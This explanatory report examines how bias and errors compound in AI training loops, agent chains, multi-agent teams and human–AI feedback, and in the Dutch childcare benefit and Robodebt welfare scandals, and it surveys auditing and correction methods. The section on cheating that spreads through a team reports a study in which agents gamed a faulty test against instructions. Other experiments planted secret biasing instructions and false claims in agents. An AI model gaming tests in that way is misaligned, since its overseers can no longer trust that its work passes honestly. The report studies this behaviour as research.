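After one round, the gender gap had grown while general knowledge had barely changed. This supports the paper's main warning that bias can increase before a model's quality visibly falls. But the claim that bias rose consistently is too strong. When the model wrote new biographies, the gap later returned almost to its starting level, while accuracy at recognising professions fell from 80% to 72%. Another test measured how often the model preferred stereotyped sentences, and its final scores were within about 2 points of the starting score. A third measure of social bias doubled in one version and rose by 40% in the other.

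*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which bias grew by 15–30% over several generations as a model repeatedly continued text. Such laboratory experiments don't show how much bias synthetic data has added to commercial models.

The amount of human text in the mixture probably matters a lot. After the initial training, Proskurina and colleagues gave their model only openings or examples from human biographies, and they cite earlier work showing that enough human data can prevent or reduce the general loss of quality. Taori and Hashimoto's formula suggests the same is true of bias. But developers can't easily measure the proportion of human text in what they collect from the web, because they often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. *Position* (2026) lists as an open question whether synthetic data compounds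 bias through feedback or "launders" it, making it harder to detect.

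## How do errors build up when AI agents and people act on each other's output?

Retraining carries errors from one version of a model to the next, often over months or years. Errors can build up much faster while an AI agent works on a single task. An agent is a program in which a language model takes a series of actions, such as searching the web or editing files. Each action builds on earlier results, which may come from the agent itself, other agents or people.

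### When any error is fatal

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the success rate per step is *p*, the chance of finishing falls to *s* after

ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps.

| Success per step | Steps until the chance of finishing falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
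| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from this formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a single-step test, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

The success rate per step may not stay constant, though. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. When they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. When the researchers edited the record of earlier answers to include more wrong ones, the models did worse at turn 100. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, so long tasks don't inevitably cause it.

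Success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show whether an agent's risk of failure per step rises or falls during a task. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the risk is constant, but concluded in 2026 that it declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the same data fit other explanations. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half carry 10%. The agent completes 63% of 10-step tasks and 47% of 20-step tasks. If it had the same constant risk on every task, a 63% success rate at 10 steps would imply 39% at 20 steps. The agent therefore seems to become more reliable during a task, although its risk never changes within any task.

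Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models and compared their accuracy on the same first steps in shorter and longer tasks. Accuracy was lower in the longer task every time, largely because its prompt contained longer lists.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

A mistake can also make the next mistake more likely by taking a system into situations it never trained on. Researchers first studied this in imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of that driver contain few examples of how to steer back from the verge. If a system trained on those recordings drifts there, it may not have learned how to steer back.

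Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of a first mistake at each step.

| Length of drive | Expected mistakes if it recovers at once | Expected mistakes if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 steps | 0.2 | 18.8 |

Without recovery, doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of mistakes. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a general limit of this kind. If a system departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and each step can cost at most 1, then over *T* steps its extra cost is at most

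*T*²ε.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposes a fix. Developers let the system act while an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches, including those its mistakes caused. They add these examples to the training data, retrain the system and repeat the process. Agents trained this way were better at steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros. than agents trained with earlier methods.

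With this method, the extra cost grows roughly as *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the system itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one mistake can add to later costs. If the expert could get the car back on course within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the drive. If a mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the extra cost can again grow quadratically. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no method can avoid this quadratic growth, even with an expert to answer questions. In decisions about people, *u* corresponds to the harm a wrong decision does before someone reverses it.

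### What repetition can correct

Checking each step can stop errors from accumulating. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate agent, which saw only the current position, the previous move and the strategy. They asked for each move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. The system made every move correctly.

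If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with one wrong answer, it wins a lead of *k* votes with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*].

With *p* = 99.9% and *k* = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves. Voting works only if the errors are mostly independent and no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If each answer has only a 40% chance of being right, the same vote picks the right answer 23% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single answer.

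Treating a model's repeated answers as votes can strengthen a social bias. Suppose a model chooses the man in 60% of close contests between equally qualified men and women. If an employer repeats the question until one candidate is three votes ahead, the man wins 77% of the time. The employer's decisions become more consistent but also more biased.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked several AI models each question at least 30 times and measured how much of their error was random and how much was systematic. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors, even among attempts at the same question. Combining several answers reduced the random share.

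This is encouraging for long tasks, but averaging doesn't reduce systematic error, which therefore makes up a larger share of what remains. Hägele and colleagues also measured bias as deviation from correct answers or desired behaviour, not as differences between social groups.

### Do teams of agents multiply errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team on tasks such as financial analysis, web research and programming. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a decentralized team, the agents debate with one another. In a centralized team, a coordinator checks their work. A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

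The paper reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams. This is an estimate of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, not of how many more tasks fail. The last column below shows each team's average failure rate divided by the single agent's.

| Structure | "Error amplification" | Tasks completed | Relative failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
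| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues estimate that task failures rose by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3, but by these averages only the independent teams did noticeably worse than a single agent. The type of task mattered more. A coordinator raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could research different parts of a question at once. On a planning task whose steps depended on one another, the coordinator cut the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. Every team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so computing used for coordination left less for the task.

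A team can also make an error more persuasive by repeating it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted false information in one agent's instructions and tracked how many other agents adopted it. In the paper's model, each repetition gives an agent another chance to accept the error. If one colleague's claim has a 20% chance of convincing an agent, the same claim from three colleagues has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³). This increase would be reasonable if the three had checked the claim separately, but they may all have copied it from one source.

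### Social bias passed between agents

Experiments on social bias in agent teams are recent and mostly artificial. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, wrote 70 questions that each ask for a choice among three people of different ages, genders and races, such as who should get priority for an organ transplant. Each agent in a chain of four divided 100% among the three people and explained its reasons, which the later agents read.

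The researchers scored how unequal each division was: a 60/20/20 split scores 0.27, and a 70/20/10 split scores 0.40. Inequality grew along the chain for all eight models tested. Giving the agents different professions or tasks didn't prevent this, although for some models an agent assigned to reflect on the earlier answers temporarily reduced inequality. Overall, the teams tended to favour younger people, women and Black people.

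The results show that agents can turn a slight preference into a strong one by reading each other's reasons. But the score would also rise if agents became more confident for an unrelated reason, such as the order of the options. The agents had to choose answers with little relevant evidence, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old.

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on newer models predict whether students would pass a course. They planted the bias themselves, by giving some agents secret instructions to favour female or male students in borderline cases. They scored bias by adding the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. A score of 0.10 could mean, for example, that each rate moved by 5 percentage points.

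One team had an agent that explained patterns in the data, an agent that made predictions and a judge. If their biases added up, instructing all three to favour female students would produce the sum of the effects of instructing each one alone.

| Model | Sum of the three separate effects | Effect with all three biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
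| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that teams amplify bias by more than the sum of the separate effects, but the mathematics course data show this clearly only for Gemini 3, one of the five models. GPT-5.4's excess is too small to distinguish from chance, and for the other three models the combined effect was smaller than the sum.

The same team included a conventional statistical predictor that had received no biased instructions. When the predictor and the language model agreed about pass or fail, the team used the predictor's estimate. When they disagreed, the judge decided. If only the language model was biased, this design reduced the effect of the bias by an average of 74% compared with a team without the statistical predictor. The reduction was smaller when the judge was biased too.

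A few biased agents may also influence a larger group. Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, had a minority of agents hold fixed, extreme opinions while the rest updated theirs through discussion. Even a small share of these agents significantly shifted the others' opinions.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

The largest of these experiments on how behaviour spreads between agents concerns cheating, not group bias. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

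When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw the record cheated.

Vaid also placed one agent that cheated persistently in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents held the share on the first problem to 12%. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the agents cheated.

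Results varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating spread among other models, probably because acceptance looked like permission and the record contained a method that worked when honest code could not pass. A biased judgement about an applicant doesn't usually help the next agent complete its task, so group bias may not spread at the same rates. But the experiments suggest that removing a bad result from the shared record may work better than leaving it there with a "rejected" label.

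### People who learn an AI's bias

People can also pick up a bias from AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The researchers trained an AI on the answers, then had new participants work with it. On each trial, these participants answered before seeing the AI's answer.

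| | Share judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| AI trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New participants before working with the AI | 49.9% |
| New participants while working with the AI | 56.3% |
| The same participants in the last of six blocks | 61.4% |

The AI exaggerated the bias because people's answers were unreliable. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it called every set "more sad". Similarly, an image-tagging program may label every woman in a hospital a nurse.

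Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's did not become significantly more biased. Those people's answers were less biased than the AI's, but it also mattered whether participants were told the answers came from a person or an AI. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI and 11% of disagreements with a person. When the researchers presented a person's answers as an AI's, participants changed their answer in 32% of disagreements. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on human review to catch an AI's mistakes.

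Accurate AI had the opposite effect in another experiment, in which people estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. An algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points increased the average bias in their estimates from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Both effects were larger in follow-up experiments in which people spent longer with one algorithm. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were about equally strong.

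Glickman and Sharot also tested social judgements using Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager 32.4% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38.2% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but they followed the process only from people to an AI and back to people. They didn't train a second AI on answers from people the first had influenced, so the experiments can't show whether the bias would keep growing. In the face experiment, participants moved towards the AI's bias but on average did not exceed it. It is also unknown how long such changes last after people stop using the AI.

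## How did errors in automated welfare systems spread harm?

Experiments can show an error passing from a machine to people, but not what happens when a government acts on errors for years. Two welfare scandals offer evidence of these longer-term effects. In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly made thousands of parents repay childcare benefit. In Australia, a scheme known as Robodebt raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Software contributed to both, but laws, office routines and weak oversight caused much of the harm.

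### How the Dutch model chose whom to check

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance and checks claims later. From April 2013 to November 2019, its benefits branch used a machine-learning model to choose which new or changed applications staff should check by hand. According to a letter from the finance ministry to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021), staff trained the model on thousands of applications they had already judged correct or incorrect. Every month the model gave each application a risk score between 0 and 1, based on indicators such as income, number of children and the distance from home to the childcare. The average score was 0.05.

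One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff included it partly because a criminal gang had claimed benefits in the names of Bulgarians, and partly because they had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score, but never enough by itself to make it high. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020) that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. It reached the same conclusion about using nationality in searches for organised fraud. In two of those searches, officials requested data on every applicant of a particular nationality.

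A disproportionate share of the 1,000 highest-scoring applications came from people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000. The ministry attributes this partly to the benefit rules, under which low-income families receive the most, but concedes that it can't rule out bias. Separating the two explanations would require comparing families with similar incomes and claims.

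The model also learned from applications it had selected itself. Retraining on such data can entrench a bias, but in this case the bias seems to have weakened. Staff also checked some applications at random, and as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, the nationality indicator lost its predictive value. The office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018.

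### From a small mistake to a large debt

A high score led to a check, and the applicant had to wait for the payment or increase. The caseworker didn't see the score or the reasons for it. If something looked wrong, the caseworker asked the parent for documents. If the parent didn't send them, or the office didn't record them properly, the office could wrongly cut the benefit.

The law then made small mistakes expensive. Suppose a parent has childcare costs of €12,000 and receives €10,000 in benefit, but can prove paying only €1,700 of the remaining €2,000. The office would reclaim €250 if it reduced the benefit in proportion to the costs the parent can prove, but €10,000, or 40 times as much, if it cancelled the benefit for the whole year.

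Such a rule also magnifies any bias in who gets checked. Suppose officials check 40 in every 1,000 families from group A and 20 in every 1,000 from group B, and a fifth of the families they check have made this mistake.

| Per 1,000 families | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families with a mistake that officials find | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Total reclaimed in proportion | €2,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
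| Total reclaimed in full | €80,000 | €40,000 | €40,000 |

Group A loses twice as much as group B under either rule, so a fairness measure based on ratios would be the same under both. But the difference in money lost between the groups is 40 times larger under full repayment.

### One family's debts

In November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled on a claim by the children of one affected mother. According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the tax office reclaimed substantial sums of childcare benefit from her in 2007 and from 2011 to 2017. She had to repay part of this directly, and the office deducted the rest from her other benefits, including those for rent and health insurance. The court found that the reclaims and deductions had a "snowball effect" and left the family in serious financial distress.

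Suppose the office demands €10,000 back from a family every year and recovers €3,000 of it by cutting other benefits. The debt grows by €7,000 a year and reaches €56,000 after eight years. The family also has €3,000 less each year for rent and other basic costs, so it may have to borrow elsewhere.

The reclaims began years before the model came into use, so the model can't have started this family's problems, although it could have prompted later checks. It is also unclear how many other victims it selected. An employee told the data protection authority that caseworkers received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month. At that rate, the model would have selected about 8,000 childcare applications in total, far fewer than the number of recognised victims. The monthly number varied with staffing, but many victims probably came under suspicion in other ways.

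The State had already accepted liability to the mother. The court held that the State was also liable to the children, because it could have foreseen the family's distress and had not taken enough account of their interests. The court stressed that the case was exceptional and that its ruling did not make the State liable to every affected child. It has yet to decide what damage the children suffered.

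Other families lost their homes, and authorities took some children into care. How often the benefit reclaims caused this is disputed, because families in financial trouble may have had other problems too. A parent who seeks an individual calculation of losses, such as a lost home, has to show that the benefits affair caused them.

### Why oversight didn't stop it

The Dutch ombudsman and data protection authority both looked into the use of nationality while the model was running. The deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013. After hearing the office's explanation, the deputy concluded that the selection rules were not discriminatory by design but could be in practice, and the indicator remained in use.

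In July 2017 the tax office told the Dutch Data Protection Authority that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the benefits branch admitted in April 2019 that these answers had been wrong or incomplete. The national ombudsman had meanwhile criticised the office's approach as disproportionately harsh.

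The office stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to deal with a backlog of complaints and objections. It shut the model down for good only in July 2020, because the model didn't comply with data protection law. The ministry later acknowledged that officials had evaluated how the model worked technically and what it yielded, but had not thought enough about its purpose or its results as a whole.

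### Compensation in 2026

By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and spent about €6.9 billion on the recovery operation, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministry answers to parliament. Recognised parents received an average of about €40,400 after a full assessment, and 60% of them received the minimum of €30,000.

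The recovery operation made mistakes of its own. A quick initial test failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later accepted, about a third of all recognised victims. Courts set the compensation office 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it missed 14,083 of them. In June 2026 the Council of State (Raad van State), the highest administrative court, concluded that financial penalties were no longer an effective incentive for the office to decide on time. The court's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that the court could not determine a realistic deadline and will keep giving the office two weeks.

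The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (July 2026) puts the number of claims for additional damage at more than 20,000, with about 26,000 expected. The government wants to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. One foundation was handling about 7,250 of these claims in July. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation was completing around 300 a month and needed to complete at least 675. At 300 a month, the 7,250 claims would take about two years.

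There is also a dispute about who the victims are. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) recounts a June 2026 report by the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. NRC relied on internal documents and seven people closely involved in the assessments, but the ministry calls NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. Part of the problem is that old records show whether the tax office sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. The ministry refuses to reassess everyone because this would cause parents more uncertainty and delay the remaining payments.

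The ministry recognises some parents as victims of individual "bias", by which it means the way officials treated them. It looks for five signs, such as stopping the benefit without an individual assessment or cutting it for the slightest irregularity. None of the five refers to an algorithm or to nationality, so the number of recognised victims can't be used to measure how much harm the model did.

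### Robodebt: an average treated as a debt

Robodebt used a simple formula instead of machine learning. Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the scheme relied on annual income data from the tax office. When there was no record of when someone had earned the money, the scheme treated it as if they had earned the same amount in every fortnight of the year.

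Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight to a person with no other income, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 in that fortnight (these rates are invented). Three people each earn A$26,000 in a year, claim the benefit only in the second half and report their earnings correctly. Averaging over the year gives each of them an income of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Earnings per fortnight, first half / second half | Benefit correctly paid | Benefit due according to the average | Apparent debt |
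|---|---|---|---|
| A$1,000 / A$1,000 | A$2,600 | A$2,600 | A$0 |
| A$1,500 / A$500 | A$5,850 | A$2,600 | A$3,250 |
| A$2,000 / A$0 | A$7,800 | A$2,600 | A$5,200 |

The third person earned nothing while on benefit and reported this truthfully, yet appears to owe A$5,200. For someone in that position, averaging can only overstate income, because any earnings elsewhere in the year raise the average above zero. This is a systematic error relative to what people actually earned each fortnight. The formula harms people whose earnings vary but takes no account of race, sex or nationality, so an audit that compared only protected groups could have missed the fault.

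The Robodebt scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and pursued supposed overpayments dating back as far as 2010–11. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry set up in 2022, found that income averaging as the scheme used it was neither accurate nor lawful. Its final report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The Commission also found remarkably little interest in ensuring the scheme was legal, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*.

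Between July 2015 and November 2019, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts, or around A$4,300 per person. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but averaging could not show which ones. Katherine Prygodicz, who launched the class action, had twice faced demands for a debt of more than A$14,000.

The scheme ran for more than four years before the Federal Court found income averaging unlawful in 2019. During that time, it added an average of about A$33 million in unlawful debts each month. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the Commission's report strongly criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which should have helped to protect the public.

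SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people went without food or died by suicide because of the scheme. The number of deaths the scheme contributed to is much harder to establish than the number of debts it raised.

The Commission considered a compensation scheme too complex and recommended raising income support payments instead. Compensation came through the courts. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a settlement of A$548.5 million, on top of an earlier one of A$112 million. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of the new settlement, an average of A$3,800 each. In total, Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, well above the debts it raised.

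The government plans to pay the compensation before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament passed a law in September to stop the payments from affecting people's tax or benefits. The company that funded the lawsuit has appealed over its own payout.

### Where each chain could have broken

Statistical errors started some of these chains, but other parts of the process determined how far the harm spread. The table lists what might have limited the harm at each step.

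| Step | Main source of growth | What could have limited it |
|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands** | | |
| Lacking Dutch nationality raises a risk score | Statistics | Removing the indicator and checking who was selected |
| A small mistake cancels a year's benefit | Legal rule | Reclaiming in proportion to the mistake |
| The office deducts the debt from other benefits | Administrative rule | Protecting a minimum income |
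| Neither parent nor caseworker knows the reason for the check | No working appeal | Giving reasons that a parent could challenge |
| **Australia** | | |
| An annual average replaces fortnightly earnings | Statistics | Testing the formula on people with complete payslips |
| Officials treat the average as proof of a debt | Administrative rule | Requiring evidence of earnings in each fortnight |
| The scheme continues until a court case in 2019 | No working appeal | Suspending debts during an early test case |

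In Australia, the simplest safeguard would have been to test the formula on a few hundred people with known fortnightly earnings before the government sent out any demands. The test would probably have exposed the error.

The Dutch chain is harder to trace to one fault. A fairer selection model, such as the one Amsterdam later tried to build for welfare applications, could have changed which families officials checked. But any family that had made a small mistake would still have risked being told to repay the full amount. Reclaiming only a proportionate amount would have protected families however they came to the office's attention, including the mother in The Hague, whose debts began before the model existed.

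## How can bias be recognised and compensated for?

A few hundred payslips could have exposed the fault in Robodebt, because they recorded what people had earned each fortnight. Auditors seldom have such a clear standard to test against. They first have to choose a standard, then decide which decisions to examine and how many cases they need. If they find a bias, they need to know its direction and size to compensate for it accurately.

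### Where to look

Bias can enter a process at steps that involve no software, so it helps to list every step first. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) adapt a method from safety engineering. Staff and outside analysts map a process, ask how each step could treat people unfairly, and rate each hazard by its severity and likely frequency. They trace its effect on later steps and propose a change of procedure. In recruitment at a machinery company and a public higher-education institution, they found hazards in up to 27% of the steps and other elements. Common remedies were an independent second review and joint decisions. Staff thought most of the remedies were appropriate, but nobody measured whether the remedies reduced bias.

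Auditors then need results for each decision and each subgroup, since totals can hide an adverse impact. In Barcelona's job-matching service, Galdón-Clavell found the largest gender gap among people aged 46 to 55, where the service shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women. The service also shortlisted people with higher qualifications about 40% less often than high school graduates. Women were 58–62% of the holders of several higher qualifications but only 37% of those with secondary certificates, so a preference against overqualified applicants would disadvantage women more than men, though it may be reasonable for entry-level jobs.

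Biases can also cancel out within a single model. It might favour women on one input and penalise them on another, so that equal numbers of women and men pass. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Antonio Ferrara (2026) detects this by calculating how much each input contributed to each decision, then training a second model to guess each person's group from those contributions. If the second model guesses better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently.

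Published audits are often much narrower. Galdón-Clavell cites a study of 391 employers covered by New York City's Local Law 144, which found that only 5% had posted an audit. In 96% of the posted audits, the reported ratios were above the four-fifths threshold. The tools may have been fair, but employers may also have kept worse results private.

### How many people does a test need?

Small gaps are hard to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of *d* between two equally large groups, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs about

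*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

people in each group, where *p* is the average rate.

| Gap between pass rates near 50% | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 |
| 10 points | 400 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 2.5 points | 6,400 |

Testing a whole chain of decisions can reveal a bias that tests of its later stages miss. In the hiring process with five slightly biased stages, 10,000 people from each group applied, and 625 from the first group and 509 from the second reached the last stage. An auditor who tested that stage alone would usually miss its 2.5-point gap in pass rates. Over the whole process, 313 people from the first group and 242 from the second got through. If the process were fair, a difference that large would arise less than once in 400 times.

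A fixed threshold such as the four-fifths rule ignores sample size. If 20 people from each of two groups take a fair test that half of all people pass, there is a 23% chance that the first group's pass rate will fall below 80% of the second's. With 10,000 people in each group, a pass-rate ratio of 0.95 can be clear evidence of bias, yet it meets the rule.

Antonio Ferrara therefore replaces the fixed threshold with a statistical test that adapts to the size of the group. The test identifies a "no-power zone" for very small groups, where there is too little data to detect even a substantial disparity, so finding no disparity isn't evidence of fairness. In Barcelona, the service shortlisted 3.5% of 285 candidates recorded as non-binary or other, compared with 11.9% of men. That gap is too wide to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

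### Reweighing the training data

One way to compensate for bias is to give some training examples more weight than others. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described a standard version, called reweighing, in 2012. Suppose a lender's records cover 60 people in group A, of whom 30 are labelled "good borrower", and 40 in group B, of whom 10 are. Overall, 40% have that label, so if it were unrelated to group, 24 people in A and 16 in B would have it. Each person's weight is the expected number of people with their group and label divided by the actual number.

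| | Actual | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |
| Group A, negative | 30 | 36 | 1.2 |
| Group B, positive | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Group B, negative | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |

After weighting, both groups have a positive rate of 40%, so a model trained on the data is less likely to associate group B with bad loans.

Reweighing is the right correction only if the true rates are equal. Suppose the records are accurate for group A but wrongly give six good borrowers in group B a negative label. The true rates are then 50% and 40%. The records exaggerate the gap by 15 points, but reweighing removes all 25 points, which is 10 too many. The lender should have kept reweighing's weights for group B and left group A's at 1, but it would have needed evidence of how many labels were wrong to know that.

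### Separate thresholds

A lender can also leave the model alone and change the cut-off. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to do this for any trained model, using credit scores as an example. Suppose a cut-off of 620 approves 80% of the creditworthy applicants in group A but only 60% of those in group B. Lowering group B's cut-off to 590 might raise its rate to 80% too, but the lender would also approve more people in group B who default. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a lender that bears the cost of poor predictions for group B has a reason to improve the score.

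Equalising both kinds of error is harder. Suppose that in group B the lender's cut-off approves 80% of creditworthy applicants and 30% of the others, and that no single cut-off for group A gives the same two rates. The lender can match them by choosing at random between two cut-offs for each applicant in group A.

| Cut-off for group A | Creditworthy applicants approved | Others approved |
|---|---|---|
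| Strict | 70% | 10% |
| Lenient | 90% | 50% |
| Strict or lenient, by coin toss | 80% | 30% |

*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects to how this treats individuals. Everyone in group A who scores between the two cut-offs has the same 50% chance, however accurate the score is in that range. Nobody in group B can get those odds, because the lender accepts or rejects each of them with certainty.

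The method also assumes that the lender knows each person's true group, as *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out. This information is often missing. In Barcelona's records, for example, 24% of entries gave no gender.

### Choosing a less discriminatory model

Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. For example, two hiring models might each be wrong about 150 of 1,000 applicants, but one might select group B at 0.72 times group A's rate and the other at 0.86 times. An employer who switches from the first to the second narrows the gap in selection rates without losing accuracy.

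A search for such a model can mislead if the developer tries many models and tests them on few people. Suppose 100 models all have a true ratio of 0.75, and chance typically shifts each measured ratio by 0.05. If those errors are independent, the highest measured ratio will be about 0.88 by luck. Testing that model on new applicants would reveal the overestimate.

The search can also level down if the developer picks the most accurate model within a limit on disparity. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum for every group instead. A hospital could require its system to find at least 85% of cancers in each group, and allow it to find 90% in one of them. Raising the worse-served group to the minimum means changing predictions that the model makes with fairly high confidence, so this approach usually reduces overall accuracy more and, in this case, causes more false alarms.

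### Keeping errors out of later decisions

Correcting one decision does not stop earlier errors from returning through the training data. Some cases should therefore have outcomes that the model did not influence. The Dutch tax office's random checks provided such cases, probably without that aim, and helped to weaken the model's reliance on nationality. A benefits office could check a random 5% of applications, whatever their score. This approach is harder in a hospital, where withholding a warning from some patients' doctors could lead to deaths, but independent evidence such as laboratory results can serve a similar purpose.

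Lenders can get such evidence from exploratory approvals. The earlier bank stopped lending to people with short credit histories after three of the first ten defaulted, although 85% of such people would repay. If it lends to ten more each quarter for ten quarters, the group's overall repayment rate has roughly a 90% chance of reaching the required 80%.

Lee and colleagues suggest exploring most where the model is least certain, within the lender's appetite for risk. They distinguish this from favouring a minority, because the extra approvals depend on uncertainty and not on group membership. However, exploration can be slow. In one simulation they cite, strategies that explored did not overtake a fixed rule until the fiftieth round. People may also reject a random procedure as unfair, especially if it is unfamiliar.

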